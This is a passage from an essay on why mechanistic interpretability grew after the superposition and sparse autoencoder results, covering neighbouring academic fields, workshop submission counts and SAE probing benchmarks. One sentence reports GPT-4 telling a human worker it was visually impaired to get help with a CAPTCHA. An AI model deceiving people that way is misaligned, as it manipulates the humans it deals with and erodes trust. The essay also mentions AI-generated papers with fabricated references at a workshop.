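The objection is more convincing as a claim about which questions researchers choose. Released SAEs make it very easy to check what a latent responds to, but they help much less with testing whether the model uses it. They also steer researchers towards models that already have SAEs. Google released SAEs for every layer of Gemma, but a student who wants to trace a circuit through a different model may have to settle for SAEs at one or two layers or rent chips to train more.

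## Academics who came from other fields

Training courses and released SAEs mostly helped people early in their careers. Established academics needed less teaching, and some saw a problem in superposition or SAEs that their own discipline already had tools for. Their papers add to the field's output, but not all of these academics moved into interpretability. Some may have relabeled existing work or borrowed a method to use in their own discipline.

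### NLP researchers and the word "mechanistic"

NLP researchers had the most closely related skills. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the SAE as an unsupervised relative of the linear probe, because both are used to find meaningful directions in a model's activations. NLP researchers had learned from their long debate over probes to compare trained representations with random ones, and the same kind of control later cast doubt on SAE scores.

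Circuits researchers and language researchers who studied model internals formed separate communities, partly because of timing. When Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", machine learning mostly meant image classification, where explaining a network by its internal parts was new, though it was already normal in language research. Once the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, the term no longer distinguished their methods from those of language researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of the term in use.

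| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate activations |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

Suppose a professor of computational linguistics trains a probe to detect whether a noun is singular or plural, and reports its accuracy. Her study is mechanistic in both broad senses, but not in the narrow technical sense, because she hasn't shown that the model uses the information. If she then edits the activations and the model switches from "is" to "are", she has a causal result, but she still falls outside the narrow cultural sense because of who her colleagues are.

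Saphra and Wiegreffe sort authors in much the same way. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL. This method makes their observation that mechanistic researchers came from outside NLP partly true by definition. It is also suited to studying who moved into interpretability, because it tracks people rather than topics.

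Practitioners had trouble separating mechanistic from non-mechanistic work by method. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda classified activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic. But he classified ROME, a model-editing method that uses activation patching, as non-mechanistic.

Tension grew when mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained in 2023 that one paper on reading and controlling models' representations ignored about five years of earlier work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Yoav Artzi and Shauli Ravfogel objected that particular findings were not new. These complaints were social media posts by some prominent researchers, and they don't show how many others agreed.

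Many NLP researchers adopted the label anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mainly to incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech said in 2024 that people about to start doctorates were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for such research. By using the term, researchers showed students, funders and the newer community that they were taking part in the discussion.

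The explanation is plausible, but it comes from two participants on the academic side who don't count how many people renamed their work or ask those people why. It also gives the SAE results only an indirect role. Anthropic's papers helped set the topics of a community that already had money and enthusiastic students, which made its name attractive.

Atticus Geiger's career shows how a researcher could adopt the label "mechanistic interpretability" without changing fields. In 2020 he was among the first to apply activation patching to neural networks, and he later led the paper *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The label was newer than his line of research, but it fits well because work on causal mechanisms meets the narrow technical definition of the term, unlike much research from the mechanistic community.

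Belinkov co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits* with Aaron Mueller and others in 2024. The study traced how SAE latents influence one another. SAEs were a new topic for him, but he had studied the internals of language models for years, so he was not new to the field. A count of people who have written SAE papers would wrongly include him as a newcomer.

Contact between the communities has since increased. The organisers of BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and mechanistic workshops often invite established NLP researchers to speak. NLP researchers are still more likely to draw on linguistics and formal language theory. Mechanistic researchers still tend to submit to general machine learning conferences or start their own workshops. The ACL's restrictions on preprints discouraged them from submitting to its venues until it changed the policy.

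Accounts differ on whether the two sides share a motive. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, write that AI safety united them. But Saphra and Wiegreffe name social responsibility, curiosity and better tools as the motives on both sides, and associate concern about catastrophic risk with the many mechanistic researchers who also belong to the alignment community.

### The limits of computing in superposition

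The toy model left open a question that suited computer scientists, which was how many operations a layer can perform when it has fewer neurons than operations. Dmitry Vaintrob and two colleagues framed this as a logic problem in which the network receives many possible features and must compute the AND of certain pairs. Each AND is a new feature that is active only when both features in the pair are active.

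Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the neurons and parameters needed to compute in superposition. Their basic argument relies on counting the possible outputs. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 possible features and must output 1,000 different ANDs in a given order. There are 499,500 pairs to choose from, which gives nearly 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so specifying one list takes about 18,900 bits. The weights must contain those bits, because networks of the same design differ only in their weights. At 8 bits per weight, the layer needs about 2,400 weights, the number in a square matrix for 49 neurons.

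In general, computing F such features takes a number of neurons that grows at least as fast as √(F log F). Doubling the neurons therefore lets a network compute at most about four times as many features. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number that a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. Before this result, nothing had ruled out that a network could also compute exponentially many features. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit and makes no errors, as long as only a few features are active at once.

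*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the limit applies to a network design that must be able to compute every possible list. A single fixed task can need less, because the weights don't have to specify a list that never changes. Vaintrob's group showed that one layer can compute all the ANDs of d features with a width that grows roughly as √d. When each input has its own neuron, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log d. For a million features, that is about 25 billion, so the formula is of little use for networks of realistic size.

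Adler and Shavit say Anthropic's papers inspired their approach. They present their bounds as a contribution to interpretability and as a limit on how far engineers can compress a model, and do not appeal to alignment. Adler and others later found one of the mechanisms from their design in small networks trained in the usual way.

Showing that trained networks compute more functions than they have neurons proved harder. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) later found that the fixed random table the network used to encode its inputs had changed the task, making the target ReLU(f) + Mf, where M mixes the features. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared.

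Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error, it again handled only half the features. They then raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, and the network handled all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The first experiment's lower loss was therefore poor evidence of shared computation, but such computation does emerge under a different objective. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that this is one task with one layer.

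*Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of the AND problem, makes a related criticism of the 2022 absolute-value experiment. Because the hidden layer was narrower than the input, the experiment couldn't easily distinguish computing on overlapping features from fitting many operations into few neurons.

Other theorists studied how a later layer can read what an earlier one has stored. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) found that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even when the later layer reads them with a simple linear map. But if the number of features active at once doubles, a linear map that must work for every combination needs nearly four times as many neurons, whereas a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about twice as many.

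*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses similar mathematics to study when a model has one correct list of features. It assumes that each activation combines at most K features and that the features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. Any other equally efficient dictionary must then use at least 2K features for some input, or at least 40 if K is 20. If real features do occur in such varied combinations, this result may answer the worry that feature splitting leaves no definite list to find.

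### Physicists and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their prediction error, or loss, falls along a power-law curve called a scaling law. Physicists have long worked with power laws. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT proposed that superposition explains this scaling law. They took Anthropic's toy model, made some features more frequent than others, and added a setting that controls how much superposition the network uses.

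With little superposition, a network of width m represents only the m most frequent features, so its loss depends on how common the other features are. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. In a network of width m, the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two random directions therefore also averages 1/m, and the loss falls in proportion, so doubling the width halves it. This holds for many frequency distributions, but not for very steep ones.

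The team compared this prediction with four families of open-weight models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. This is good support for such a simple theory, but the test treated each token as one feature and measured overlaps only in the table that turns the last layer into predictions, not in the middle layers, where interpretability researchers usually train SAEs. The team also had to assume that the loss from a model's limited depth behaves similarly.

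Yizhou Liu had previously written about quantum measurement, where the most evenly spread arrangements of directions also appear. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2025, and *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to the course of training. The toy model clearly attracted the MIT team, but their interest is in performance rather than alignment. Elhage and colleagues had looked for ways to remove superposition or interpret models despite it, while the MIT team suggests encouraging it so that small models can match larger ones. Following that suggestion might make models harder to interpret.

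Another group of physicists does give AI safety as its reason. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale by averaging over the fine detail and adjusting the remaining quantities so that the large-scale predictions stay correct. The team wants a similar method for networks, with a proven limit on how much the discarded details can affect behaviour. Such a limit would help rule out dangerous behaviour that depends on details too small for researchers to examine.

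Greenspan and colleagues hope to follow the path from the toy model to SAEs by building a "toy model of renormalisation" first and a practical tool afterwards. They admire how quickly the earlier work progressed, and put the time from the toy model to the mainstream adoption of SAEs at under a year. That estimate is slightly too short, since *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared thirteen months after the toy model. They also see feature splitting as a hint that their approach could work, because a general latent for scientists that splits into separate latents for Einstein and Turing resembles a physical system viewed at finer resolution.

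This is a research agenda, and neither the model nor the tool exists yet. Several of its authors were already interested in neural networks. Anindita Maiti, for instance, co-wrote a 2021 paper connecting neural networks with quantum field theory. Another author, Vaintrob, had helped pose the AND problem. The superposition results can't have been what first interested such people in networks, but the results did give them an example of how theory could lead to a useful tool.

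### Sparse coding and neuroscience

Sparse coding researchers had worked on the mathematical problem behind SAEs since the 1990s. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as combinations of a few elements from a learned dictionary, and the elements resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen also co-wrote Zeyu Yun's 2021 study, which applied dictionary learning to a transformer before the toy model existed and without Anthropic's help. According to Greenspan and colleagues, AI safety researchers then imported the ideas themselves, and some of the specialists' later work has corrected what those researchers built.

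One correction addresses the one-step encoder, which gave d₁ + d₂ only half the correct strengths in the earlier example with three directions 120° apart. Matching pursuit, an established signal processing method, finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what is left. If it allows only positive strengths, it might begin with d₁ at 0.5. The remainder fits d₂ best, with strength 0.75. Two more steps raise the strengths to 0.875 and 0.94, and further steps bring both close to the correct value of 1.

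Demba Ba, a signal-processing researcher at Harvard, co-wrote two papers on SAEs. In one, Valérie Costa and colleagues (2025) used matching pursuit to extract features arranged in hierarchies. The method's repeated steps need more computing power, and they don't resolve Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder could find features the model itself can't access. In the other paper, Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argued that every SAE design assumes a particular arrangement of features, so it may miss those arranged differently.

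Specialists in dictionary learning also ask whether the data determine the directions. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with the wrong dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025), who derived the optimal SAE exactly for certain kinds of artificial data. It recovered the true features only when they were extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the usual training objectives can have several different solutions, and traced absorption and dead latents partly to this. Both results apply to simplified models, so they show how SAEs can fail but not how often. They would also matter to someone with no interest in alignment, because the same question arises for any data.

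Neuroscientists had a puzzle similar to polysemantic neurons. Some neurons in the brain respond to combinations of task features, a property called mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied such neurons in the prefrontal cortex and argued that the mixing makes it easier for other neurons to separate many different situations. In Orhan and Ma's (2015) model, however, mixing made it harder to recover each stimulus on its own.

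The comparison with superposition is loose, so a neuroscientist would recognise the question but couldn't simply carry over the answers. In these studies, every feature of the task has a value on every trial, whereas superposition depends on most features being absent on any given input. The older studies also measure how many situations a group of neurons can separate, not how many features fit into a layer.

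### Protein and genome models

Biologists train language models on sequences of amino acids or DNA instead of words. These models can predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation, but their neurons are also unreadable. SAEs suited biologists because experts had already labelled the parts of proteins in large databases. Biologists can often check a latent against these labels, whereas researchers working with human language have to invent a description for each one.

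In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ESM-2, a protein model, and compared the latents with known features such as binding sites. They found up to 2,548 latents that matched 143 known biological concepts, but only 46 neurons, which matched 15, counting the best layer for each. They took the difference as a sign that the model stores most concepts in superposition. Some latents followed a clear pattern that had no label in the database, and the team used others to suggest missing labels.

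In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. With the start-up Goodfire, they used an SAE to find latents for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Etowah Adams and colleagues expressed the ambition behind such work in the title of their 2025 study of protein models, *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*.

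Researchers who apply SAEs to protein and genomic models justify the work by what it might teach them about biology. Most of them use SAEs without leaving their field, so an SAE paper on proteins is weak evidence that anyone joined interpretability, let alone alignment. Matching a latent to a database label also doesn't show that the model uses that information.

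## How much the field grew, and what caused it

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of people entering the field, and a count of papers can't separate people who change fields from biologists who borrow SAEs. The available sources are two estimates of jobs, some searches of academic databases, submission figures for three workshops and a survey of SAE research. They all show fast growth, but several exaggerate it.

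### Jobs and indexed papers

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on the team itself. The team had hired ten people during 2023, so unless others had left, it began that year with seven members at most. The estimate comes from a notice about open jobs, which doesn't list the other 33 positions. It probably leaves out doctoral students and people on short grants, who did much of the early work on SAEs.

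A public tally of AI safety organisations from September 2025 lists about 120 full-time staff at interpretability groups, including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce, a research laboratory founded in 2024. At face value, the number of positions more than doubled in seventeen months. But because the tally puts each organisation in a single category, it misses the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which comes under general safety research, and it may include people at Anthropic who do other safety work.

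Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted papers instead. They searched Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings, for "mechanistic interpretability" and for "explainable artificial intelligence", the wider field of methods for explaining what AI systems do.

| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | 7.7 times |
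| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | 2.1 times |

Mechanistic interpretability grew 7.7 times, compared with 2.1 times for explainable AI, but from a base of only three papers in 2022. If Web of Science had listed eleven papers that year, mechanistic interpretability would have grown no faster than explainable AI. The index almost certainly missed more than eight, because most of the community still posted its work on websites and forums.

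The index misses both early and recent papers, so it measures growth accurately only if it misses the same share every year. That share probably fell as researchers began submitting to academic conferences in 2023. Suppose researchers wrote 60 papers in 2022 and 120 in 2024, and the index caught 5% of the 2022 papers and 19% of the 2024 papers. It would list 3 papers for 2022 and 23 for 2024, a nearly eightfold increase, although output had only doubled.

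The published figures are also inconsistent. The yearly counts add up to 35 papers, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give a total of 24 for the same phrase in April 2025.

Their main analysis used Scopus, another database, and included preprints (papers posted before peer review). They found notable growth from 2020 onwards, which they connect with the arrival of the term "mechanistic interpretability". A count from arXiv, where most machine learning preprints appear, would be more useful, especially if it separated first-time authors from established ones, but no such count seems to exist.

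### Three workshops

Submissions to the field's own workshop are a better measure, because the people who submit have chosen the label themselves. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. One of its organisers, in *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy. People could submit papers of four or eight pages, as well as software, datasets, negative results and work outside the usual methods, so the barrier to submitting was low.

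The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions, according to Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. The second, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, received 320, and the third, at ICML in July 2026, received 801.

ICML as a whole also grew, from 9,653 submissions in 2024 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*) to 23,918 in 2026 (Heidelberg University, *ICML 2026*, 2026). The conference grew by a factor of 2.5 and the workshop by a factor of 5.6, so the workshop more than doubled relative to the conference.

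Some of that gain may be AI-generated papers. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, who chaired the programme in 2026, often read an abstract three times without understanding it. They ran every submission through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and found more such text than in earlier years. Before reviews began, they rejected 59 of the 801 papers for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references.

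Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from roughly 13 papers to 190. This increase made up more than a quarter of the workshop's total growth, and single-author papers contained more AI-generated text than average. The share of submissions from people who were first author of more than one also rose, from about 6% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, when one person was first author of six.

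These shares imply that the number of different first authors still rose fivefold, from just under 140 to about 700. This is the closest the published figures come to a count of people. But many of the 700 may have been in the field for years, and others may never submit another interpretability paper.

Counting only accepted papers wouldn't reliably remove the AI-generated ones, because some reviews were also AI-generated. In 2026 the detector flagged the entire text of 17% of reviews. Arditi and colleagues found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both AI-generated and human-written reviews, and the AI-generated reviews gave them scores 1.38 points higher on average. The workshop did seem to filter out AI-generated papers when choosing spotlight papers, the ones the organisers singled out for attention. More than 90% of these had less than a quarter of their text flagged.

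Submissions also grew faster over time, doubling about every 15 months between the first two workshops and about every five months between the second and third. Arditi and colleagues think AI tools probably contributed a good deal, though they don't try to separate the causes. This late acceleration fits the spread of capable coding agents much better than it fits research results from 2022 to 2024.

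Attendance is harder to inflate than the number of submissions. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 event, reports that over 600 people attended the workshop at NeurIPS 2025. Some were probably curious visitors from elsewhere in machine learning, but the interest was clearly real before the latest surge in submissions.

### What people worked on

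Research on SAEs grew from almost nothing to a busy topic in about two years. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed, 1 is dated 2023, 18 are dated 2024, 53 are dated 2025 and 66 are dated 2026. They warn that these counts are not a growth curve, because their search concentrated on 2024 to 2026 and on language research, and 2026 was not over. They also date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts towards 2025. The survey dates the GPT-4 paper by Gao and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption to 2025, though both first appeared in 2024. The rise would come earlier if studies were dated by first appearance.

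Other subjects stayed important. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability between 2020 and 2023. Only three are clearly about superposition or dictionary learning, while five are about finding circuits, with one study in both groups. Even at Anthropic in April 2024, six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, only one of the three main interpretability teams worked on dictionary learning, while the other two worked on attention and circuits.

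This evidence is mostly about established researchers. Arditi and colleagues studied who wrote the workshop submissions and how, but not what they were about, so nobody knows what share of the new first authors worked on SAEs. If only a tenth did, the results could hardly have recruited most of them by offering a research problem, but that explanation would be much more plausible if the share were two thirds. This figure would be more informative than any of the growth rates, and someone with access to the submissions could produce it in a few days.

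### The timing fits several causes

The growth began before the toy model appeared, though the model could have sped it up. Publications in the Scopus search began to rise in 2020, MATS opened in 2021, and Nanda's TransformerLens repository dates from the month before the toy model.

The number of the field's papers in Web of Science tripled between 2022 and 2023. The SAE results can explain very little of this, because *Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023 and journals and conferences take months to publish papers. *Toy Models of Superposition* came out early enough to contribute, but ChatGPT was released only two months later. Most research projects take longer than that, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with monthly counts. Conjecture's December 2022 report is clearly linked to the toy model paper, but its three researchers were already working on alignment.

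The indexed papers also don't show a jump after the first SAE results. Their number grew by a factor of 2.6 between 2023 and 2024, slightly less than the year before, while growth in explainable AI sped up somewhat. The 2023 count for interpretability was only 9 papers, too few for the slowdown to mean anything.

The workshop figures can't show whether the first SAE results caused the growth, because the counts begin after those results. The deadline for the first workshop was 29 May 2024, about a week after Golden Gate Claude, so its 143 submissions can serve as a baseline for the effect of that demonstration and of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. But by the next count, seventeen months later, Google had released Gemma Scope, new interpretability companies had opened, and language models had become much better at writing code and papers.

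Researchers' accounts could fill some of these gaps, but there are few of them. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite existential risk, not superposition, as a common reason newcomers joined the field in the early 2020s. Bloom, Kissane and Lin had all started working on interpretability before they took up SAEs. No one appears to have asked a large sample of newcomers what they would have done without the superposition and SAE results.

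### Other explanations

The language-model boom is the most important rival explanation. ICML more than doubled in size in two years, and explainable AI did the same over an earlier two-year period, though superposition explains little of either increase. If interpretability had grown only as fast as ICML, the workshop would have received about 350 submissions in 2026, so ICML's growth rate leaves about 450 unexplained.

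Even this comparison probably overstates interpretability's relative growth, because ICML covers many subjects unrelated to language models, and research on language models has almost certainly grown faster than the rest. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe researchers moving into language from other areas as GPT-3 and its successors appeared. A fairer baseline would be submissions about language models alone.

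In NLP, a new kind of model drew people into interpretability without a finding comparable to the superposition and sparse autoencoder results. Researchers who studied the insides of language models had often struggled to find an audience, but that changed quickly when transformers took over the field. BlackboxNLP began in 2018, four years before the toy model of superposition, and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

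Open-weight models made much of the research possible, but their availability doesn't explain why people chose interpretability. GPT-2 had been available since 2019. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which Cunningham and colleagues used, and Meta's first Llama models both appeared in 2023, but these models were just as useful to people who wanted to test how models behave or train them further.

Grants and jobs may be one way the results attracted people. If a charity funded interpretability because its staff admired the toy model, the paper had its effect through the money. The money is a separate cause only if the charity would have paid anyway. Some money clearly came before the paper, since Anthropic and MATS both supported interpretability before September 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that some generous resources could disappear if alignment researchers turned away from interpretability,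 which suggests that some funders pay for the hope of safety more than for any particular technique.

The reason for Anthropic's ten hires in 2023 is also unclear. The company may have expanded the team because superposition looked solvable, or because it was growing rapidly and had already planned to spend more on interpretability. Either way, new jobs at a famous company give students a reason to learn the skills required, even if they care little about superposition. Application records from funders and employers might show whether interest rose after particular papers, but none seem to be public.

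Prestige was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for interpretability research to attract outside interest. In June 2022, three months before the toy model, Anthropic introduced SoLU, a change to a network's neurons designed to give more of them one clear meaning. SoLU seems to have had few followers outside the company, and Anthropic later decided that it wasn't the right approach. Conjecture was far less famous, but other people wrote about and reproduced its interim report on SAEs within months.

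Anthropic's readership surely helped draw researchers in. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus of the whole community. Zeyu Yun and colleagues' 2021 study did not attract researchers on a comparable scale. It had neither Anthropic's readership nor the toy model's argument behind it, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered.

Earlier findings about circuits may also have drawn people in. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, induction heads excited NLP researchers because they explained how a pair of attention heads works together, while previous studies had described heads one at a time. Kissane's first project in the area was to reproduce induction heads.

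In November 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, described another influential circuit, the one that ARENA's learners reproduce. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

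This study offered newcomers much of what the toy model did. Anyone could run GPT-2 Small and try the method on other tasks, and TransformerLens was well suited to such projects. Finding circuits by hand was slow, so people wanted software that could do it automatically. Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, led the development of such a method in 2023. Without the toy model, some of the people who took up superposition would probably have looked for circuits instead.

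### Two neighbouring fields

Evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, are a useful comparison because they are also part of alignment but had no equivalent of the toy model. The evaluation groups METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all date from 2023. In the September 2025 tally, these three had about 100 technical staff between them, compared with 65 at interpretability groups founded in 2023 or later.

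Half of the evaluation staff worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. Without the institute, the new interpretability groups had slightly more staff than the evaluation groups. Apollo also did interpretability research, so the categories overlap. But evaluations clearly grew quickly without a single result to prompt the growth. Demand was strong because governments and AI companies wanted to know whether new models were dangerous and were willing to pay for tests. Interpretability would probably have grown without superposition too, since some of the same funders wanted it and the models would have been just as puzzling.

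By contrast, the same tally lists only three active groups, with eight staff in all, working on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and make decisions. The largest earlier group, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ended in 2024. The field is this small even though it has deep questions and close connections to logic and probability, and many of its researchers entered it because they feared a catastrophe from AI.

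People have credited the superposition and SAE results with several qualities that could attract researchers. Looking for the same qualities in the two neighbouring fields helps to show which ones mattered.

| | Superposition and SAEs | Evaluations | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scientific puzzle | Yes | No single one | Yes |
| Cheap experiments | Yes, on small models | Yes | Few experiments of any kind |
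| Numerical score | Yes, for methods | Yes, for models | No |
| Vivid demonstrations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links to known mathematics | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Safety motive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth since 2022 | Fast | Fast | Little |

The entries are judgements, and three fields are far too few to establish a rule. Evaluations also had government money, which agent foundations did not. Still, the two fields that grew, interpretability and evaluations, both offered experiments, scores and demonstrations. Agent foundations did not grow despite having a puzzle with mathematical connections, and evaluations grew without one.

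### Which qualities drew people in

Ease of experimentation is the strongest explanation for the field's growth, because comparisons within interpretability support it too. Trying SoLU meant training a new language model, while trying the toy model took a laptop and an afternoon. Both came from the same company in the same year and dealt with the same problem, but far more researchers followed up on the toy model. The comparison is imperfect because the toy model also had a more surprising result.

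Released SAEs spare a newcomer most of the effort of finding circuits by hand before a first result. A researcher working by hand may spend months on one behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka seem to disagree, since they attribute the small size of mechanistic interpretability to the expertise and effort it takes to dissect a complex model, but their explanation best describes the work done by hand.

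Some people also joined the field because it offered a score to improve, though fewer than one might expect. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that choosing a loss function let them treat dictionary learning as "a standard machine learning problem". On a fixed computing budget, doubling the number of latents in an SAE means halving the number of training steps, so they measured the loss for many combinations and looked for the lowest at each budget. Researchers already planned the training of language models this way, so someone trained in ordinary machine learning could contribute without first learning about circuits.

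SAE design is the main topic of 28 of the 138 studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, or about a fifth. It accounts for 5 of the 18 studies dated 2024, but only 10 of the 66 dated 2026. Most of the recent studies examine what latents mean, trace circuits or apply SAEs to some other task. Speech and images account for 11 studies in 2026, up from one the year before. A score may have helped SAE research get started, but it can't have been the main reason researchers took it up later.

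Vivid demonstrations are the most intuitive explanation for interpretability's appeal, but also the hardest to test. Golden Gate Claude may have led some people to study the field, but nobody has published figures that would show it, such as weekly visits to Neuronpedia or applications to training programmes before and after May 2024. Evaluations also had memorable demonstrations. In 2023, testers reported that GPT-4 had told a human worker it was visually impaired to get help with a CAPTCHA. If demonstrations did attract people, they probably helped both fields.

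Polysemantic neurons had been publicly known since 2017, but the puzzle they posed had little visible effect on the size of the field, which grew only modestly for years. The toy model of superposition then gave researchers a hypothesis they could test and a list of questions they could answer in weeks. This seems to have contributed more to the field's growth than the puzzle did, although the language-model boom began at almost the same time and may also have drawn people in.

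Superposition's mathematical links to compressed sensing, scaling laws and sparse coding drew in theorists such as Adler and Shavit and the MIT physicists, who would otherwise have had little reason to write about it. These links added little to the field's size. They account for at most a few dozen of the papers described here, and several of their authors kept working on their old subjects.

The safety motive was present in all three fields, so it can't explain why one grew faster than another. It may explain why someone chose any of them over ordinary machine learning. Safety or alignment is the main topic of only 17 of the survey's 138 studies. That count doesn't measure motives very well, because a researcher who improves an SAE in the hope of detecting deception would be counted under SAE design. But many of the other topics, such as text analysis and document retrieval, don't require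 a safety motive, and by 2026 plenty of researchers were using SAEs to work on them.

The toy model of superposition could convince a student to join the field in 2023, whatever later experiments showed about real models. In the same notes from April 2024, Tom Henighan of Anthropic compared superposition with caloric theory, which explained heat as an invisible fluid that flows from hot objects to cold ones. The fluid doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to analyse steam engines in 1824, and his analysis led towards the second law of thermodynamics. Henighan thought that future experiments might well disprove superposition too, but that using it would still be worthwhile.

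## Whether people stayed when the results were disputed

By early 2025, researchers had trained thousands of SAEs but had rarely shown that one could do a practical job better than an existing method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they knew of only a few promising cases, such as Samuel Marks's use of SAE latents to remove a bias from a classifier, and of two failures. In one, single neurons had separated geographical facts better than latents did. In the other, simpler methods had been better at making a model forget knowledge useful for bioweapons. Over the next two years, critics tested SAEs more widely and then questioned whether superposition explained polysemantic neurons at all. Anyone who had entered the field to work on SAEs or superposition had a reason to reconsider.

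### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a task that seemed to suit SAEs: detecting a known property from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had run on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each question, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the text and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained a linear probe and four other standard classifiers directly on these activations.

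For the SAE probe, the team first passed the activations through an SAE from Gemma Scope and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They then trained a simple classifier on those latents alone. If latents correspond to concepts, using only a few relevant ones should make the classifier less likely to fit noise, which would help most when examples are scarce.

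To test whether SAEs added anything, the team imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set, a group of examples set aside for this choice. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared the practitioner's final results with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding options can make the results worse. For example, an SAE probe might score 0.90 on the validation set against 0.88 for the linear probe, so the practitioner picks it, but then score 0.84 on new examples where the linear probe would have scored 0.86.

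With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making "yes" answers very rare or very common, or mislabelling up to half the data. SAE probes performed better on some questions but did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions.

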